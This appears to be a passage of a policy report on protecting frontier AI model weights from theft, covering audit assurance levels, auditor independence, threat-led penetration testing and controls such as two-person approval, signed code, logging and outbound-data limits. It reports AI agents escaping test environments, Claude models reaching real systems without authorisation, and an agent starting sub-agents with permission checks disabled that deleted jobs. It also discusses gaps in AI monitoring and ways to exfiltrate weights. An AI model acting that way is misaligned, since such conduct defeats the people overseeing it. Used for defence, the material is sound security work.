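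The finished overlays will be voluntary. For now, an auditor applying SP 800-53 to a lab's model weights has to decide which controls matter and how strict to make them, so two auditors could easily reach different results.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits against the same standard can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale covers misuse and accidents as well as security. Their cost figures are their own loose estimates.

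| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to the model, an organisation chart, written statements, a few interviews | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Sloppiness and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
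| AAL-3: high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system, person or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, unannounced visits, hardware to take apart | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

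An assurance level rates the audit, while RAND's security levels rate the lab's defences. An auditor could conclude from an AAL-3 audit that a lab's security is terrible. A report that put a lab at SL4 after an AAL-1 audit would deserve very little weight, because the auditor would be relying mostly on what the company said.

AAL-1 is especially weak for security. Much of the work at that level is questioning the model, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from its answers about who can copy its weights. The auditor otherwise has only an organisation chart, some statements and a few conversations. In the leaver example, the auditor could do little more than read the policy. An auditor would normally need AAL-2 to get the records for the sample, and AAL-3 to watch every departure as it happens.

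Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 would follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. It covered an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might commit sabotage and did not concern the protection of weights from theft.

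The big step in the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, where the auditor stops assuming that the company is honest. This matters for security even though the lab and the auditor both want to keep thieves out. A security chief who expects a bad report has a motive to steer the auditor away from the worst server, and a lab about to sign a government contract has a motive to let it happen. Brundage and colleagues observe that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, even after more than a century of practice. An AAL-2 report is therefore good evidence of how careless a lab is, but weak evidence of whether it was candid with the auditor.

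### Auditors inside the company

Outside auditors usually stay only for a short time, but large companies also have an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls all year and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues describe the choices an AI lab would face in creating one.

A security audit can examine an AI lab's models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. If theft is the main concern, the audit should start with the systems, because testing a model's behaviour does not protect its weights. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and their findings stay accurate for longer, but a company's oversight can look sound on paper while its technical controls fail, as happened at Equifax.

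A lab could staff the audit team with its own employees, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and already work within the company's security controls, but they may find it hard to criticise colleagues, and outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but the lab has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the lab brings in specialists and decides what each may see. A lab can also change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

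Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, which may not be often enough for a lab. Anthropic, for example, doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and a company growing that fast will have teams and access lists that last year's auditor never saw. Quarterly audits would keep up better but take a lot of engineers' time. An urgent review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. Automatic checks run constantly and interrupt staff least, but someone has to build them first and then audit the checking software too.

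Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to replace outside audit. In the standard cautionary example, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and by the time of the 737 MAX the company was approving 96% of the parts itself. In surveys, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

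An internal team would probably find more of a lab's everyday faults than an outside auditor who has only a few weeks. A lab could sensibly have its internal team check every departing employee throughout the year and have the outside auditor test whether that team does its job.

### The auditor as a target

An auditor who is allowed to see everything is an attractive target for spies. Breaking into a small audit firm, or bribing one of its staff, may be easier than attacking the lab.

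In a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access to a model adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. The study, which Google supported, is about outside organisations that evaluate models, but much of its analysis also applies to security auditors. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

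Security auditors rarely need the ability to change a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind of access. They do need to examine the computers that run the models, and Hurel and colleagues rate access to that infrastructure as high-risk because credentials could be stolen and access could outlast its purpose. They cite a case from August 2025 in which thieves stole the access tokens of Drift, an outside firm's chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of those companies' data.

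The audit report is another prize, since it may contain a list of the lab's weaknesses with the worst ones at the top.

One reply is that auditors can inspect material without taking it away. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors who check governance should get no technical access. Specialists who need it would work in a clean room, a closed environment where they can't copy text, attach a drive or reach the internet, and where the lab logs everything they do. Hurel and colleagues add credentials that expire automatically and a security check of the outside firm before it gets access. Newer tools would let an auditor run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems outside normal use.

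This reply is convincing for most of an audit. An auditor can check former employees' accounts using names, dates and account records, without access to the model weights. A few supervised visitors also add little to the risk from employees who already have access.

This argument is less convincing for the deepest audits. AAL-3 involves years of continuous monitoring, which may require a lasting connection between the lab and outsiders. AAL-4 brings in several teams with full access. If one firm audits several labs, a break-in at that firm could expose the weaknesses of all of them. At some point, giving auditors more access must weaken security more than their findings improve it, and nobody seems to have worked out where that point is.

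### Who pays the auditor

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Andersen also audited arrangements it had helped design. A security firm that sells a lab its monitoring system and then audits the monitoring has the same conflict of interest.

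Defenders of the usual arrangement can point out that it works tolerably well in much of the economy because rules restrain it. Brundage and colleagues would apply many of those rules to AI. Under their proposal, payment could not depend on the result, lead auditors could not own shares in the lab, people who move between labs and audit firms would have to wait before working on related audits, and a public body would inspect the auditors.

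In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. This rule fits AI badly, because a specialist firm that worked equally for five labs would get 20% of its fees from each. The firm could take on clients in other industries, but it might then be less specialized in AI.

Alternatively, someone other than the lab could pay. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, funds run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and large customers. They require outside payment for AAL-3 but don't recommend a particular payment model, since there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But that incentive covers only the losses they insure, and many cyber policies exclude at least some attacks by states, so an insurer might have little reason to check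 whether a lab could withstand one.

As long as audits are voluntary, changing who pays would still leave auditors under pressure, because even one who works for free needs the lab's permission to come back. Only a legal duty to be audited, or customers who refuse to buy without a report, would remove that pressure.

A lenient auditor can usually produce a clean report without lying, by accepting a narrow scope that leaves out the research computers and reporting truthfully on the rest. A customer reading such a report should therefore find out who chose the scope and what the lab asked the auditor not to examine.

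## Penetration tests and what a clean result shows

An auditor who checks a lab's controls one at a time can miss the gaps between them. Penetration testers can find those gaps by trying to breach the lab's systems "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might" (UK National Cyber Security Centre, *CHECK penetration testing*). A 2008 NIST guide notes that most testers look for combinations of weaknesses, because several flaws together can give more access than any one alone. For example, a help desk might reset passwords without checking who is calling, and an engineer's account might still open an old backup of a model. Separate reviewers could rate each problem as minor, but an attacker could use the two together to get the model's weights.

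### Neighbouring kinds of test

| Exercise | What happens | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | A program looks for known flaws | New or obscure flaws, and mistakes by people |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders look for flaws under published rules and get a reward for reporting them | Whatever the rules forbid |
| Penetration test | A team attacks agreed systems for an agreed time | Everything out of scope, and often the defenders' reaction |
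| Red-team exercise | A team pursues a goal across the whole organisation, without most staff knowing | Attacks the team has no time, skill or legal right to try |
| Physical entry test | Testers try to get into a building or a server room | Attacks from a distance |

Bug bounty rules can exclude many kinds of attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sets terms for outsiders who report flaws, forbids them to trick employees or contractors or to attack other people's accounts. Companies understandably don't want thousands of strangers trying to deceive their staff. But attacks through people are among the easiest ways to get at a lab's secrets, and a year with few bug reports is little evidence that such attacks would fail.

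A red-team exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack. Suppose testers reach the model weights at two labs through the same flaw. Security staff at the first lab spot them on the third day and cut them off, while nobody at the second notices until the report arrives. A plain penetration test might record the same finding for both, but the second lab is much less secure, because copying terabytes takes time and an alert team could interrupt it.

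Physical tests can be part of either exercise. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) provides for both announced and unannounced attempts to get past a building's entry controls. The 2008 guide warns that guards need a way to verify that an apparent intruder is a tester.

### From scope to retest

The lab and the testers first agree on a scope. If the lab rents its data centres, their owners have to agree too. The scope can mislead readers, just as an audit's can. For example, a test of the public website doesn't cover the research computers.

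They then write rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do, when they must stop, whom they call if something breaks, and how they protect any private data they see. These rules matter because testers can crash a live system, a risk that experience can reduce but not remove. At a lab, a crash could interrupt a training run that has already taken months.

The rules should also bar the testers from copying the real weights. The lab can instead have them try to steal a file of random numbers that is the same size as the model, stored where the model would be and protected in the same way. If the testers get this file out of the building or the network unnoticed, a thief could have done the same with the model.

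The lab must also decide how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test they start with only public information, while in a grey-box test the lab gives them some inside knowledge. Real attackers may spend months studying a target, but testers have only weeks, so a black-box test can be less realistic than it sounds. The European Central Bank's guide to testing banks, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), therefore favours giving testers information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no ethical limits. It adds that the more relevant information an organisation shares, the more it gains from the test.

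After the attack, the testers report how far they got and what path they took. The lab fixes the flaws, and someone tests the fixes. The lab also has to address what caused the flaws. If testers find a password in a shared spreadsheet, deleting the spreadsheet removes that flaw, but the next team will find another one unless staff get a better place to keep passwords.

Security people disagree somewhat about what penetration tests are for. The NCSC compares a test to a health check that finds problems early. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary entry for software testers, compares it to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the company's own people are doing their daily work properly. The second comparison is more useful for judging a lab, because a serious flaw that surprises the lab's security team also points to a weakness in the team's daily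 work.

### What banks do

Ordinary penetration testers mostly choose their own methods, whereas threat-led testers base theirs on intelligence about real attackers. British regulators have used threat-led testing on financial firms since 2014 in a scheme called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the firm and the regulator first agree on which services matter most and which systems support them. An accredited intelligence company then works out who might attack the firm and what they could learn about it, and writes attack scenarios. An accredited testing company carries these out on the firm's live systems. Finally, the firm fixes the weaknesses under the regulator's supervision.

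Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test. The regulator approves every change to the group's membership, and the firm must report a suspected leak immediately. The regulator also normally gets the results unredacted, so the firm can't keep them to itself.

TIBER-EU, the European counterpart, requires at least 12 weeks of active testing and at least three scenarios that together cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its tests are not graded pass or fail. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that EU law requires significant banks to go through threat-led testing at least every three years.

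If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, and log it. The testers then carry on from the next stage. Without leg-ups, strong outer defences could use up all 12 weeks, and nobody would learn what an intruder could do once inside. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the target or switch off security controls.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) pools findings from 13 tests, in which the testers most often posed as state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. It counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Testers exploited unpatched computers, passwords in open file shares, help desks that barely checked who was calling, and monitoring that failed to detect data leaving the network. A criminal gang could use most of these weaknesses too. Regulators watch the tested firms closely because of their importance,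 so it would be surprising if young AI companies did much better.

### Would it suit labs?

The ECB says other sectors can use its framework, and the three scenarios are easy to adapt to an AI lab: a foreign service recruits a contractor to copy the weights, an intruder alters training data, and a saboteur stops a training run.

Leg-ups would be especially useful for labs because they can stand in for things that testers may not do. No reputable firm will bribe an engineer or threaten someone's family, but the lab can give the testers the access that a bribed engineer would have and see how far they get. This doesn't test whether a spy could recruit the engineer, but for a large lab facing a determined state, that question is probably less interesting than how far the spy could get with the engineer's access.

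Other parts fit less well:

- A private intelligence company can study many known attacks on banks. It has few public cases of states going after model weights, and the agencies that know more keep it secret. TIBER-EU partly allows for this by letting one scenario go beyond what known attackers have done.
- Three years is too long for companies that change as fast as labs do.
- The British regulator can hide individual banks in a pooled report on 13 tests. A pooled report on four or five labs would hide very little.
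- Much of the scheme's force comes from a regulator that chooses who gets tested and supervises the repairs. A lab that adopted the method voluntarily would get a better test, but could still ignore or bury the result.

Even so, a lab could adopt the secrecy, the scenarios and the leg-ups tomorrow, and test much more often than a bank does.

### What labs publish about their tests

Outsiders can more easily learn that a lab has had outside checks than what those checks found. Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates among its credentials for commercial products and invites customers to request copies of its compliance documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) described an adversarial test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. The test produced a 26-page report for the company and, in May, some published findings.

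Publishing more is possible. METR publicly posted an audit report on its own testing platform, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), and the Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI gave the public an actual result. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reports that cybersecurity and national security professionals are troubled by the lack of truly independent review of the labs.

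Labs have good reason to keep the full list of weaknesses private. But a lab could publish who tested it, for how long, what was in scope, what access the testers started with, whether they reached the stand-in for the weights, and whether staff noticed. Once the repairs are finished, little of this would help an intruder. It would help readers a lot, because what a clean result shows depends heavily on these details.

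### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose that 50 of 100 labs have a route to the weights that a state attacker could use, and that all 100 hire testers who would find such a route 20% of the time. The testers find the route at 10 of the 50 vulnerable labs. The other 40 get clean reports, and so do the 50 labs without a route. Of the 90 labs with clean reports, 40 are vulnerable, so a clean report lowers the chance that a lab is vulnerable only from 50% to 44%.

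Suppose 50 of 100 labs are vulnerable, and testers would find a route into a vulnerable lab 80% of the time. Then 10 vulnerable labs get clean reports, as do the 50 labs that aren't vulnerable, so 10 of the 60 labs with clean reports, or 17%, are vulnerable.

In general, if *p* is the chance that a route exists before the test and *d* is the chance that the testers would find it, the chance that a route exists despite a clean report is

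*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

This assumes that testers never report a route that doesn't exist, which is reasonable if they have to demonstrate it.

| Chance that testers find an existing route | Chance of a route after a clean report, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

The right-hand column is for readers who think a top-priority state operation nearly always succeeds. A clean report from weak testers should hardly reassure them, and even one from excellent testers shouldn't reassure them fully.

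Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions differ. Seven independent tests, each with a 20% chance of finding the route, would together have about an 80% chance of finding it. But if the lab hires the same people with the same tools every year, they will probably miss the same things, and the seventh clean report will add almost no evidence beyond the first.

One way to estimate *d* is to plant harmless weaknesses in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find. Another is to hire two teams that don't talk to each other and compare their results. If one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and two are on both lists, the second team found two of the first team's ten. That suggests a detection rate of about 20% and a total of roughly 10 × 8 / 2 = 40 flaws, of which the teams have found 16. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.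 Both methods measure how well testers find individual flaws, which is only a rough guide to whether they would find a complete route.

**The testers therefore have to resemble the attacker in the lab's threat model.** A good commercial firm has roughly the people and money of a criminal gang, so its clean report can be decent evidence that the lab would resist criminals. The same firm is a poor substitute for an intelligence service with years to work and a stock of zero-days. SP 800-53's entry on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, states that a test measures resistance only within limits such as time, resources and skills. This is a reason to seriously consider testing by government agencies, which *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes in the strictest of its options for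 regulating labs.

A failed test is much easier to interpret than a clean one, because the testers have demonstrated a way in. A lab that fails a test by a strong team, fixes the problems and then withstands a new attack by an equally strong team has given better evidence of its security than a lab that has only passed tests by weak teams.

### Testing with AI

AI could raise the detection rate cheaply. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

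Quinn, who covered those tests for the news site Digit, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That doubt is harder to justify now, because by September Hacktron had used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI, and agents from several labs had hacked their way out of test environments.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most careful public review of the model's abilities. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to make a system do something its owner didn't intend. Testers need both, because suspected flaws take a long time to check by hand and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

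To measure how well AI models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so some of the rise may come from more searching rather than a better model. Curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, is a useful check because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that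 earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

The curl result is fair evidence against a huge leap in AI's ability to find flaws, but weak evidence of how AI would do against a lab. Few outsiders have examined a lab's internal code, so it should have far more flaws left to find. A claim from Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, may be a better guide. The company said leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. It sells security products and was describing its own project, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

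Models have improved since then. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, completed 36.7% of the runs in the security firm Irregular's benchmark of full attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

Cheaper testing lets a lab test more often, which shortens the time a flaw stays open. A flaw that appears at a random time stays open for half the interval between tests, on average, plus the time it takes to repair. If repairs take 30 days and every test finds the flaw, yearly testing leaves it open for about 213 days on average. Weekly testing cuts this to 34 days, and daily testing to about 31. Once a lab tests weekly, repairs account for nearly all the remaining delay, so it would gain more by hiring people to fix flaws than by running more tests. Epoch AI also expects that if such models become widely available, defenders will need to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful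 attacks.

Attackers can use the same AI testing tools. They need only one route, they have nothing to repair, and they don't care if they crash something. The lab, however, can give its AI testers the source code and a full map of the network, and it can use its newest model before its customers can. It isn't clear which side gains more. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed think established measures, such as limiting what agents may do and watching for odd behaviour, can largely contain the danger. If they are right, frequent testing is most valuable as a check that those measures still work.

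A clean report also goes out of date faster than it used to, because an attacker six months later will use newer AI models than the testers did. A report should therefore name the models used as well as the date. The testing agents are also a risk, because they need broad access and compile a list of unfixed flaws.

AI also helps much less with testing staff, buildings and hardware. In the earlier example of a lab with a 50% chance of having a route, suppose the route is equally likely to run through software or through one of these. If AI testers find 95% of the software routes, but the testing as a whole finds only 10% of the others, there is still about a 32% chance that a route exists after a clean report. In nearly all of those cases, it runs through staff, buildings or hardware.

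## Digital controls that keep model weights from being copied out

An intruder who gets into a lab's network still has to reach the weights and then move a very large file out. Labs place controls along that path, and an auditor can check them one at a time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six kinds of attack the company planned for. Four involve getting in through employees' devices, suppliers' software, offices or cloud servers. The other two are expanding existing access and getting the data out.

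### Fewer copies, fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs its own protection, and a thief can target the least protected one. The simplest control is therefore to keep few copies and store them centrally. A lab that sells its model widely can do this only to a limited extent. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so it depends partly on other companies' security. It requires these partners to have controls equivalent to its own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company document of that name, Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder as it adds computing sites whose security varies.

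To stop copies from spreading, Anthropic blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its secure perimeter. An auditor can test the block with a harmless stand-in file, then ask for an inventory of copies and search for any that aren't on it. A search for exact duplicates would miss a copy that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which is half the size of the original, so the auditor should also ask for an explanation of every very large file.

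Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for their work. It limits what a thief gains from one stolen account. If 120 accounts can read the weights and only 35 did so in the last three months, the lab should probably revoke that access for most of the other 85.

Indirect access is harder to find. Engineers who can't open the weights file may be able to edit the list of people who can, reset the login of a colleague on that list, or change a program that reads the file. An auditor who checks only the access list will miss these engineers.

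### Hardware keys and stolen logins

A hardware login key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It stops phishing, in which an attacker builds a fake login page and collects what people type. The key responds only to the genuine web address, so the attacker can't log in with what an employee types into the fake page. The auditor should look for ways around the key, such as a help desk that gives a temporary code to anyone who claims to have lost their key.

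The key also doesn't help much after the employee has logged in, because malicious software on the laptop can steal the string that keeps the session open. Three of the ten weight-security controls that Anthropic described in February 2026 address this. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. An auditor can copy a test account's session string to an outside computer and see whether it works there.

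Programs often log in with an API key, a plain string that works for whoever holds it. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get such a key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted the company. The contractors didn't get any weights. Permission to send questions to a model is separate from permission to read its weights file, and an auditor should check that no key grants both.

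### Approval by two people

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. These controls stop a thief with one stolen account or an employee acting alone, but not two people working together, and they help little if the second person approves everything.

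Requiring a second person's approval protects better against colluding insiders when the system picks the approver at random than when requesters pick their own. Suppose two of the 40 people who handle these requests work for a foreign intelligence service. If requesters choose, the two can always approve each other's requests. If the system picks at random from the other 39, each request has only a 1 in 39 chance of reaching the accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees the suspicious request.

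An auditor can use the approval records to check whether approvers actually review requests. If they accepted all of last year's 900 requests, most within ten seconds, the lab has two-person approval in name only. The auditor should also compare the approvals with the storage system's record of who opened the weights file. Any access without an approval means there is a way around the approval system, and administrators often keep one for emergencies.

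The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, calls for technical enforcement. One option is to split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. At least one of them must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff.

### Signed code

Machines usually load the weights without any person involved. The servers that answer customers do this too often for anyone to approve each load by hand, so the lab has to control what code those servers run.

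After reviewers approve a program, the lab can sign it cryptographically with a secret key. The signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the program, and the servers that hold the weights run only programs with a valid signature. An intruder who doesn't have the key can't sign a copying tool or an altered program, so neither will run on those servers.

In 2025 Anthropic required signed changes and extra reviews for its most sensitive code, and allowed only approved programs on employees' devices. It said that this restriction on programs and its threat-detection software block "less sophisticated malware". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is much stricter. In the isolated areas that hold the weights, it bans interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result immediately. Many researchers work this way all day, so the ban would probably be one of the standard's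 least popular rules.

A signature proves that someone approved a program, but the program may still be harmful. The auditor can try to run a harmless unsigned program, which the system should block. They can also find out who holds the signing key and check a sample of releases to see whether anyone approved their own work.

### Logs

Logs may let the lab interrupt a theft, though they don't block one. The best evidence that logging works is a live trial in which the auditor opens one of the lab's honeypot files and measures how long someone takes to respond.

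Monitoring often has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that copied a file without deleting anything might have gone unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such computers.

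Monitoring may cover only a sample of activity. Anthropic's AI monitor read 0.2% of some internal model traffic. At that rate, it has only about an 18% chance of reading at least one request in a sequence of 100. Sampling may be reasonable for model traffic, which is expensive to read in full. Records of who opened the weights are far smaller, so a lab should keep and check all of them.

### Limits on outbound traffic

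If an intruder gets past all of these controls, a limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights can still slow them down and make unusual traffic easier to notice.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. It called them more specific to protecting weights than its other measures, many of which follow standard practice elsewhere. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder with deep access would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems.

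Later accounts don't show how close Anthropic has come to that goal. In February 2026, Anthropic said only that the limits made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". It listed the same ten controls in August, but redacted caveats about six of them without saying which six. These accounts don't give the speed the limits allow, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

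Other labs are harder to compare. Google's safety framework lets the company choose its own measures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* uses a limit on outbound data as its last line of defence. OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the standard, but that doesn't show that either company has built such a limit.

### How low the limit has to be

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it:

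| Outbound limit | Full file | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 32 kilobits per second | 16 years | 1 year | 58 days |

The last two columns matter because a thief can take a much smaller, damaged copy of a model and repair it later with further training. Companies compress their models only moderately, since they have to run them efficiently. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress model weights 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss.

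Brown and colleagues have better evidence for the lower figure. They compressed a small model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, closer to 14-fold, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model of 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, though it got far less repair training. They got the highest figures by measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and didn't test whether that model still worked.

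I would not be reassured by these gaps if

 I were setting a limit, because larger models appear easier to compress and methods improve. A lab should base its limit on the smallest useful copy a thief might make, with a margin for better compression:

limit = size of the weights / (compression factor × time the theft should take)

The lab in this example would need a limit of about 32 kilobits per second, or 340 megabytes a day, to make a theft take a year despite 16-fold compression. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 86 million tokens of text a day. A thousand researchers could each receive 86,000 tokens a day, which is more than most people would want to read. But AI agents working outside the protected area could use up the allowance quickly.

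Slowing a thief down helps only if the lab is likely to notice the theft. If the chance of detection is *p* per day and the theft takes *T* days, the chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% chance of detection per day, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and one who needs 12 days succeeds about 89% of the time. Brown and colleagues use the same formula and acknowledge that it ignores that a busier thief might be easier to detect.

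### Testing the limit

An auditor can send out a stand-in file and time the transfer. The test should cover every exit, including backup links and remote maintenance links, and use many connections at once. If the lab limits each connection to 1 megabit per second but allows a thousand of them, a thief can send data out at a gigabit per second.

Reading the settings of these controls is a poor substitute for testing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and then got into real computer systems without authorisation.

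The auditor should also check whether an administrator can lift the limit, since an intruder may have stolen an administrator's account. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires hardware to enforce the limit to guard against this, but leaves the maximum speed as an open question.

Some legitimate transfers, such as moving weights to a new data centre, have to exceed the limit, and each exception gives thieves an opportunity. The SL5 draft would have staff carry such data on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the training run.

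### Why public models are harder to protect

A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes per token, sends out about 4 terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the model in the example. Its outbound limit therefore has to average at least 370 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out the full weights in 12 hours.

Customers would notice if their answers stopped, but the thief could take just 1% of the capacity to avoid being noticed. At that rate, copying the full file would take 50 days, or about three days with 16-fold compression. A limit that works well for an internal model therefore does little to protect a popular public one. The SL5 draft says its limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs, and calls for other controls if they aren't.

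One such control is to inspect outgoing data and block anything that doesn't look like an ordinary answer. A thief would then have to hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a 3.6-terabyte model, with 200,000 fake accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day and hidden data in a tenth of the output. The theft would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%.

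If each account also received one image a day, the theft with compression would take less than four days, because images contain far more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold its weights.

A lab can also divide its service among many groups of servers and limit each group's outgoing data separately. With a thousand groups, each needs to send only 4 gigabytes a day, so stealing the full file through one group would take 500 days, or 31 with 16-fold compression. This helps much less if the intruder controls the software that manages all the groups, because they can take a different piece of the file from each.

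Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden watermark that records where and when the lab made a copy of the weights. It could show the lab which copy leaked, though it doesn't prevent theft. The watermark survived some further training, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

### Confidential computing

A lab can encrypt weights on a disk or while they travel over a network, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in memory to use them. Anyone who controls the machine can read them there, including the cloud company that owns it. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. On an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, the full process would work like this:

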